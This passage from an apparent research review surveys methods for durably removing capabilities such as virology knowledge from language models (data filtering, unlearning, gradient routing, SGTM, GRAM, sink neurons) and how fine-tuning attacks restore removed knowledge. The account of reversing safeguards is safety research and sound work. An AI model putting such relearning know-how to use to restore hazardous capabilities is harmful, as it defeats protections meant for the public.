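The method also doesn't suit skills. Programming exercises all draw on the same abilities, so practice on some improves performance on the others, even in a model that starts with no programming ability. To test for a skill, the developer has to compare how quickly the ablated model and a filtered model learn it instead.

### Deletions that last

The most durable result so far comes from models that never learned the subject because it was filtered out of their training data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned such models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. The models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing defences added after training, which typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' knowledge of threats, but it quickly undid *circuit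 breaking*, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics.

This sets a high but not absolute standard for an ablated model. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues say anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They think good training data would be harder to get, since the biology data and tests they used are part of a collection that cost over $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also answer questions about threats when the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

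Filtering training data seems to keep knowledge out of a model better than it keeps out tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text from its training data. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests than an unfiltered model. They suggest that this is because facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a willingness to comply requires no precise information. If so, a filtered model may set a high standard for judging whether knowledge of viruses has been removed, but a low one for rudeness.

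Permanently deleting material from a model that has already learned it is much harder. Xu and colleagues report one apparent success, when they restricted unlearning to the most influential weights. Forget accuracy fell from 78.9% to 37.8% and rose only to 46.9% after retraining. But accuracy on the retain set also fell by almost 10 points, and they retrained only on half the retain set, whereas in their main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Their description of the result as "seemingly irreversible" is fair.

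*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that unlearning is usually easy to reverse because it mostly changes the directions in which a model's activity varies most, and retraining restores those directions first. Moving the changes to directions in which activity varies less made the unlearning harder to reverse.

### What a score on a frozen network leaves out

A disentanglement score summarises a network's activity at one moment. Two networks with identical activity, and so the same score, can relearn a capability at very different speeds because their weights can respond differently to training.

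Two toy networks, A and B, each have a single unit that multiplies its input *x*, which is either 1 or −1, by an incoming weight *u*. An outgoing weight *v* multiplies the result, so the output is *u* × *v* × *x*. The capability is to output *x*, and ablation has set *u* to zero in both networks. The outgoing weight *v* is 10 in network A and 0.1 in network B. The unit's activity and the output are zero in both networks for every input, so every score based on activity is the same.

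Suppose we now train both networks with a learning rate of 0.01 to reduce half the squared error. The first update changes *u* by 0.01 × *v*. In network A, *u* becomes 0.1 and the output is 10 × 0.1 × *x* = *x*, so the capability is back after one step. In network B, *u* becomes 0.001 and the output is 0.0001 × *x*. Network B takes about 300 steps to get halfway to *x*.

Setting only a unit's incoming weights and bias to zero, as Zhou and colleagues did in image networks, silences the unit but leaves its outgoing weights intact. If the developer also sets the outgoing weights to zero, neither set of weights receives any training signal in a unit like the one in the example, so ordinary fine-tuning can't revive it. An attacker could still restart the unit with small random weights or train other units to replace it.

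Measures based on the weights as well as the activity would distinguish A from B. But they would still depend on assumptions about the attacker, because relearning speed isn't a property of the network alone. The same unlearned model recovers faster when retrained on forget data than on unrelated text, and the score is calculated before anyone knows which one the attacker will use.

### Could a score still predict relearning?

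A disentanglement score could be a useful warning that retraining will restore a capability, though not proof. If a decoder can read the forgotten facts from the remaining units, fine-tuning only has to train a new readout, which should be quick. Low completeness is a similar warning because it suggests that units other than the ablated ones also hold the information.

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this idea. Its measure, J-Access, uses questions about fictitious authors whose names an unlearned model no longer gives in its answers. It translates activity in the model's middle and later layers into words by estimating how the layers that follow would transform it, then checks whether part of the author's name is among the top ten. The result is scaled so that a model that never learned about the authors scores 0 and the original model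 scores 1.

Across 398 unlearned models, the median J-Access was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored higher than the one that had never learned about the authors. Song and colleagues then retrained a selection of the models on some of the authors and tested them on others. Models with a higher J-Access regained more knowledge (rank correlation 0.35) and needed fewer steps to do so (rank correlation −0.70). J-Access therefore predicted speed fairly well and the amount recovered weakly, and it couldn't predict which individual facts would return.

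J-Access also stopped working as soon as the researchers trained a model to lower it. The model's score improved, but it recovered more after retraining because it had learned to store the knowledge in places the measure didn't cover. A developer who trained a network for a high disentanglement score and then used that score as evidence of a clean deletion would run a similar risk.

Xu and colleagues found that the distance between a model's activity before and after unlearning was another early signal of whether a model would recover. It was about 10 and 12 for the two models that recovered, and 133 for the one that didn't. But this measure compares two networks instead of scoring one, and here it mainly identified the model that had lost everything.

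Failure to decode the information is much less reassuring. Deeb and Roger note that simple decoders do badly on models unlearned with one common method, even though clever prompts can still extract the knowledge. *OpenUnlearning* found no clear pattern when it used decoders to compare methods. In networks A and B, the remaining activity contains nothing to decode, yet one of them relearns the capability in a single step.

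No published study appears to have tested whether completeness or CInfoM predicts relearning, but doing so with small models would take little compute. Researchers could train a few dozen networks that differ in how modular they are, score them, ablate the units assigned to one capability and retrain, using a filtered copy of each network as the reference. They should compare networks that lost the same amount of the capability in the ablation, because otherwise the score might predict only the initial damage.

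## Training a capability into units chosen in advance

A developer who trains a model from scratch can reserve some units for a capability before training begins, then arrange the training so that text about the capability mainly changes those units. The developer then knows which units to ablate without searching for them, but still has to find out how much of the capability ended up elsewhere.

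### How gradient routing works

Each step of ordinary training starts with a forward pass, in which the network turns an example into a prediction. In the backward pass, the training program works back through the layers from the error in that prediction and calculates each weight's *gradient*, which is how much a small change in that weight would change the error. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

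Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, changed only the backward pass:

1. The developer decides which units each kind of example may train.
2. The network processes the example with every unit on, as usual.
3. As the program works back through the network, it multiplies the gradient at each unit by a number called the mask. A mask of 1 lets the gradient through and a mask of 0 stops it.
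4. The program adjusts the weights using the gradients that got through.

In code, this takes one extra line per layer:

`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

Here `act` is a unit's activity, and `detach()` returns the same number but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. If the activity is 3, the result is 1 × 3 + 0 × 3 = 3 with a mask of 1, and 0 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 3 with a mask of 0. The prediction is the same in both cases, but with a mask of 0, the example can't change the weights that produced the 3.

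### Splitting a network that encodes digits

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on images of handwritten digits. One network compressed each image into the activity of 32 units, and a second rebuilt the image from them. They trained the first 16 units only on images of 0 to 4, and the other 16 only on images of 5 to 9.

To check the split, the researchers trained another network, which they call a certificate, to rebuild all ten digits from one half of the units. Training the certificate doesn't affect the units, so the certificate works like the decoders described earlier.

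The table shows the certificate's average error per pixel when it used the half reserved for 5 to 9. A good split has a high error on 0 to 4 and a low error on 5 to 9. The activity penalty discourages units from being active, and the correlation penalty discourages the two halves from being active together.

| Training | Error on 0 to 4 | Error on 5 to 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routing, both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
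| Routing, activity penalty only | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Routing, no penalties, a separate decoder for each set of digits | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| No routing, both penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing, no penalties, trained on 5 to 9 only | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the last row, the network never saw the digits 0 to 4, yet the certificate could rebuild them as well as the digits it was trained on. Strokes and curves useful for one set of digits are presumably useful for the other. Blocking updates therefore can't guarantee that the information is absent. The activity penalty helped because it discouraged each half from encoding anything not needed for its own digits.

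The same approach worked in a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, but accuracy fell significantly. The researchers' brief checks suggested that the routing, not the penalty, caused the drop.

### Expand, route, ablate

The next experiment used a language model with 28 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The forget set was every story containing a word such as "tree", "forest" or "woodland", about a fifth of the total. The procedure has three steps:

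1. *Expand:* add 64 neurons to each of the first five layers.
2. *Route:* train the model on all the stories. The new neurons learn normally from every word. The original neurons in those layers learn less from words that are typical of the forget stories.
3. *Ablate:* delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on 64 retain stories to repair general damage.

For the most typical words, such as "tree", the mask on the original neurons was −0.75. A negative mask reverses the update, so training made these neurons worse at predicting "tree". This does more than keep the forget data from updating them, and it could suppress the capability as well as remove it.

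Cloud and colleagues hid some of the labels and treated unlabelled forget stories as retain stories, to imitate real data, where nobody finds every relevant document. Whenever labels were missing, their method raised the loss on forget stories more than data filtering did, and the advantage remained after fine-tuning on 64 forget stories. Their method also worsened performance on the retain set, and did so more as they routed more data.

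The results with complete labels were less favourable. Data filtering resisted retraining best. RMU, which scrambles internal activity on forget data, produced the highest forget loss at first, but retraining undid most of it. Once general damage was corrected for, expand-route-ablate only matched RMU in resisting retraining. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

A control model with the same extra neurons but no routing lost almost nothing when the researchers deleted them, so the routing made the model depend on the new neurons. But the ablated model behaved differently from a model trained on data with the text about trees filtered out. Given the opening of a story about a big oak tree, the data-filtered model continued fluently about a character named Bob who went to buy thread, while the ablated model produced broken sentences about squirrels and cold weather.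 The ablated model's continuation of an opening about a girl named Lily was mostly fluent.

### Absorption

Filtering fails when labels are missing because every unlabelled document trains the whole model. With gradient routing, an unlabelled document also trains the whole model, yet much of the capability still ends up in the reserved units. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption* and suggest how it happens:

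1. The labelled documents train the reserved units to recognise and predict the target material.
2. These units are also on when the model processes an unlabelled document about the same subject, so they already help to predict it.
3. The remaining error is small, which leaves the other units little reason to learn the same thing.

Absorption therefore requires the reserved units to be on while the model processes unlabelled text. DEMix, an older design that the researchers used for comparison, doesn't meet this requirement because it has a separate block of neurons, called an expert, for each type of data, and only one expert per layer works on a given document. The retain expert has to predict unlabelled forget stories without the forget expert, so it learns about trees itself. Unless every forget story had a label, switching from the forget expert to the retain expert improved performance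 on the forget set, because the retain expert had trained on far more text.

Absorption can also draw in more than the developer intended. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the running total that passes between layers. The words most closely aligned with that dimension included "California", "Sacramento", "Oregon", "Texas" and "Florida". Drawing in related words is useful if the developer couldn't label them all, but deleting the dimension would probably also affect what the model writes about Texas.

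### A test on virology

The largest model in *Gradient Routing* has about 700 million parameters. The researchers chose 20 words and word parts related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After ablating these neurons, they fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on general web text and then for 20 steps on two biology documents from the collection that accompanies the WMDP benchmark. The table shows the loss at each stage.

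| Text | Before ablation | After ablation | After both rounds of fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP biology documents | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| The same, ignoring the 20 routed words | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

The ablation alone wasn't selective for biology, since it raised the loss by 1.94 on general text and 1.69 on biology. The selective effect appeared after fine-tuning, when the loss was 0.03 above its starting value on general text and 0.18 above on biology. Most of this gap remained when the researchers ignored the 20 routed words, so the model hadn't merely become worse at predicting those words.

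This is weak evidence of removal. The attack used only two documents, and there was no data-filtered model to show how high the loss should have been.

### Closing a gap in the masks

In the original method, forget data can still change some weights that survive the ablation. Masking the activity of a neuron outside the reserved set stops a forget example from changing the neuron's incoming weights. But the gradient for its outgoing weights doesn't pass through the mask, so the example can still change those. Chang and colleagues made models memorise whole sentences by changing only outgoing weights, so these weights could store a lot of the knowledge that the ablation is meant to remove.

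Shilov and colleagues closed this gap in December 2025 with selective gradient masking (SGTM). It calculates all gradients normally, then sets the gradients of protected weights to zero before the update. SGTM reserves attention heads as well as neurons, and applies the masks in every layer. For text known to belong to the retain set, it switches the reserved units off during the forward pass, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.

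| Text | Units on | Weights that change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as forget | All | Those of the reserved units |
| Labelled as retain | All except the reserved units | All except those of the reserved units |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The first experiment targeted Spanish in a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. The researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for it. With perfect labels, the ablated model was almost as bad at Spanish as one trained on perfectly filtered data.

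They then measured how much the rest of the network had learned from unlabelled Spanish text. They first trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, to find the loss to expect from each amount. Then they trained a model with SGTM and hid the labels on 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After ablation, its Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives a leakage of about 0.7%. Data filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because every document it misses becomes ordinary training data.

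With up to 40% of the labels hidden, leakage in this model stayed between 0.5% and 2%. It was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters. These figures may be too low because ablation can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if the model retains some ability in Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by adjusting each token's overall probability before measuring the loss, but not when they measured leakage.

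They also looked for direct evidence of absorption. With all masks off, Spanish test stories produced much larger gradients, relative to the size of the weights, in the reserved units than in the rest of the network. This fits the proposed explanation, but the model had trained with perfect labels and had already separated the languages. The test shows where an unlabelled story would push such a model, but not whether separation develops as easily when labels are missing from the start.

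### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

A more realistic experiment used a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. The target was biology, about 4% of the text. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removes biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removes articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

Losses are hard to compare across subjects, so the researchers estimated how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. The table gives that amount as a share of the computation used to train the unfiltered model.

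| Model | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| SGTM after ablation | 1% | 62% | 95% |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter did, but it lost 5% to 6% of the computation used for general knowledge. The filtered models did better on general knowledge than the unfiltered one because their training used the same amount of computation on fewer subjects.

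Retraining confirmed that the loss of ability in biology was not superficial. The researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it was as good at biology as the unfiltered model. The model treated with RMU needed 13 million biology tokens, the weakly filtered model 85 million, and the SGTM and strictly filtered models 92 million each.

A generally worse model might also relearn more slowly, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models that they had stopped training early, when their general loss was about as high as SGTM's. SGTM then took about as long as the weakly filtered model to relearn biology. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that ablation had hidden some of the knowledge only superficially.

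The result is less impressive as a test of deletion, because the model had learned little biology. Before ablation, it was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation, probably because one attention head and 64 neurons per layer were too few to learn the subject well. In a version with more reserved neurons and looser masks, the figure was 70% before ablation and 12% afterwards. This version is a better test of whether ablation can remove a capability that a model has, although the first is fine for a developer who only wants a model without biology. Ablating the second version left more biology than either filter did.

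### Several removable modules

Roland and colleagues extended the idea in July 2026 so that one training run produces a model with several removable capabilities. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives every layer a large shared core and a small module of neurons for each capability. A layer's output is the sum of the outputs of the core and whichever modules are on.

For text about one capability, the core and the matching module are both on. Training always updates the module on this text, but updates the core on only some batches (30% in the first experiment below and 50% in the larger ones). For general text, training always updates the core, and sometimes a randomly chosen module is on as well. After training, the developer removes a capability by leaving out its module.

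They report results as a *compute ratio*, the amount of training an ordinary model needs to reach a given loss divided by the length of its full training. Suppose an ordinary model's loss on virology after *s* steps is 10 × *s*^−0.1, and it trains for 10,000 steps, ending at a loss of 3.98. If the ablated model's loss is 4.19, the ordinary model reached that level at about step 6,000, so the compute ratio is 0.6. The losses differ by only about 5% because loss falls slowly late in training. A ratio of 0.6 means the ablated model is noticeably worse at virology but retains much of the capability.

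The first test used a model with 26 million parameters and children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, had their own modules. The table shows average compute ratios. For the last column, the researchers first fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 text sequences from each removed topic.

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
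| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Add-on weights (LoRA) | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

LoRA here means training a model on general stories only, freezing it, and then training a small set of extra weights for each topic. MaxEnt trains an already trained model to be as uncertain as possible about the data it is meant to forget.

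GRAM's scores were very close to those of data filtering in every column. Even the filtered models had a ratio of 0.78 on removed topics, because predicting a story about aliens mostly takes knowledge of ordinary English. Retraining almost completely reversed the effect of MaxEnt. DEMix had low scores everywhere because each expert had to learn English from its own share of the stories.

GRAM stayed fluent with the module off, unlike the ablated model that wrote broken sentences about the oak tree. Given a story opening about a strange whirring sound outside a boy's house, it wrote about an alien when the module was on and about small robots working in the fields when the module was off.

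### Larger models and missing labels

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four capabilities: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and programming in Lisp. Text on these four subjects made up 1% of the training text in total. GRAM and LoRA roughly matched data filtering, before and after retraining on about half a million tokens per subject, or about 1.3% of the unfiltered model's training text on each subject. MaxEnt again lost most of its effect after retraining.

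GRAM's advantage over LoRA appeared when several capabilities were on at once. Turning on all four modules didn't affect GRAM's performance on virology, but turning on all four sets of LoRA weights made the model worse on virology and on the other subjects. That advantage matters more to a company that wants to offer customers different combinations of capabilities than to a developer who wants to delete one capability and publish the rest.

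GRAM also did much better than filtering and LoRA when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters with half the labels hidden, updating the core and all the modules together on the unlabelled text. With every module off, the compute ratio on the four removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. General performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. The researchers think absorption explains the difference but haven't tested this directly. They also had to make the modules much smaller than in the other experiments to get good results. These figures were measured before any retraining, so they don't show how quickly the model would relearn the subjects.

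The researchers then compared models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, both filtered and GRAM models fell further behind the ordinary model on the removed subjects, and retraining recovered less. The widening gap is probably real, because small models mostly learn general language, which a filtered model can learn too, while large models learn more facts that appear only in specialised text.

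The trend in retraining is harder to interpret, because the retraining data stayed the same size while the training data grew. The half a million tokens used for retraining equalled about 22% of the virology text available to the smallest model, but only 0.2% of that available to the largest. Roland and colleagues say this shrinking share is one reason for the trend. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each.

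They also note that they measured only loss, not task performance, and that they don't know how instruction training would affect the separation. They add that there may be no method that can separate capabilities that depend on largely the same knowledge.

### Limiting updates and training with units off

Gradient routing limits which weights the forget data can change, and it trains the rest of the network with the reserved units off so that the rest doesn't come to rely on them. Roland and colleagues varied these two parts of the method separately in the story model.

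First, they varied how often text about the four special topics updated the core:

| Share of special-topic batches that update the core | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

When text on the special topics always updated the core, retraining restored the removed topics almost completely, so limiting these updates made the removal last. But limiting them also meant the core learned fewer useful things from that text.

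Next, they varied how often a random module was on during training on general stories. When the modules were always off, the core alone had a ratio of 0.98 on general stories, but turning on a module lowered this to 0.87. When a module was always on, the core came to depend on it, and the ratio without any modules fell to 0.79. When a module was on in 40% to 80% of batches, the ratio was about 0.93 with or without a module.

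This second setting affected the removed topics much less. As the modules were on more often, the ratio after retraining fell from 0.90 to 0.83, probably partly because of the general damage to the core. Training with units off therefore mainly protects what the developer wants to keep. The 700-million-parameter virology model was not trained this way, which may be why ablation so badly damaged its performance on general text.

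The experiments with SGTM support the first conclusion. When Shilov and colleagues let biology text change the outgoing weights of all neurons, the model did better on general knowledge, but the trade-off between keeping that knowledge and losing biology knowledge was worse than with either filter. They didn't test leaving out the step that switches off the reserved units, so their results can't confirm the second conclusion.

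Training the rest of the network to work without the reserved units can also conflict with absorption, because it means switching those units off for some text, and absorption needs them on for unlabelled text. In the Wikipedia experiment, SGTM switched them off for only a tenth of the non-biology text. Any biology hidden in that tenth would have trained the rest of the network directly.

### Removing one article out of six million

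Reserving separate units for each target works for a few subjects but not for millions of documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) instead shares the reserved units among all documents. Its models, called NULLs, build on the same team's earlier work on *memorization sinks*, neurons that are each active for only some documents and tend to collect what the model memorises. The earlier design didn't record which documents had trained which sinks, so it couldn't remove a chosen document.

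In the new design, each layer has 500 backbone neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 sinks. When the model trains on a Wikipedia article, the article's title determines which 100 sinks are on. There are far more possible sets of 100 sinks than the 6 million articles, so each article can have its own set.

Articles train the backbone as well as the sinks, and the separation comes from competition between these two groups of neurons. When an article states a fact that appears nowhere else, both groups receive the same signal, but every other article also changes the backbone and disturbs what it learned. Each sink is on for only about 1 article in 80, so it suffers less interference and learns the fact first. Once the sinks predict the fact, the error is small and the backbone has little left to learn. But when a fact appears in many articles, each repetition reinforces it in the backbone.

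Ghosal and colleagues tested this in a billion-parameter model. For each fact, they compared the probability of the right answer with the average probability of several plausible wrong ones. They removed an article by replacing its sinks with those of the most similar other article. The model then lost most facts that only the removed article contained and kept those that other articles shared. It also kept some facts found only in the removed article, but a model retrained without that article could predict these too, so a model can infer them from other knowledge.

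The researchers also removed the seven Harry Potter books, which they treated as a single source. When they fine-tuned the model on part of the books with the sinks off, it relearned the rest at about the same rate as a model that had never seen them. Fine-tuning reversed the effect of NPO, a standard unlearning method, within 10 steps.

This removes the influence of chosen documents, which isn't the same as removing a capability. Whatever the model learns from many documents stays in the backbone by design. If a thousand articles each explain how a virus spreads, removing the influence of one changes little. A developer could treat all the articles as one source, but would have to decide to do so before training.

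Leaving an article's sinks off doesn't delete anything, so if the weights are published, anyone who knows the rule for choosing sinks could turn them back on. The developer could permanently set the article's 100 sinks to zero, but every other article would also lose an average of 1.25 of its own 100 sinks. Ghosal and colleagues mention permanent deletion but evaluate only the version that changes which sinks are on.

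### Where a disentanglement score would fit

All four teams judge success by what the model can do after ablation, usually compared with a model that never saw the data, and by how the capability returns when the model is retrained. None relies on a disentanglement score. The closest equivalent is the digit network's penalty on correlated activity, and training without it weakened the split only slightly.

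Methods that train a capability into units chosen in advance don't need a disentanglement score to find those units, and a score wouldn't reliably predict the effect of ablating them. Each sink in the Wikipedia model serves about 75,000 articles. If we treat each article as a factor, a sink is about as mixed-selective as a unit can be, yet switching off the right combination of sinks cleanly removes one article's facts.

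The story model might show the opposite problem. A module could respond only to alien stories, and so score perfectly, even if those stories also trained the core. But how well retraining restored the topic depended largely on how much the stories had trained the core. A score could detect this only if it also covered the core, where many neurons will respond to the word "spaceship" even if they store nothing specific about alien stories.

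GRAM could still supply the networks for the experiment proposed earlier, which would test whether CInfoM or completeness predicts relearning. Varying how often special-topic text updates the core produces networks that differ in how well their deletions last, and the locations of the reserved units are known. Researchers would have to keep all the modules on while recording activity, because if they turned on the alien module only for alien stories, as in much of the training, its units would seem to detect aliens no matter what they had learned.
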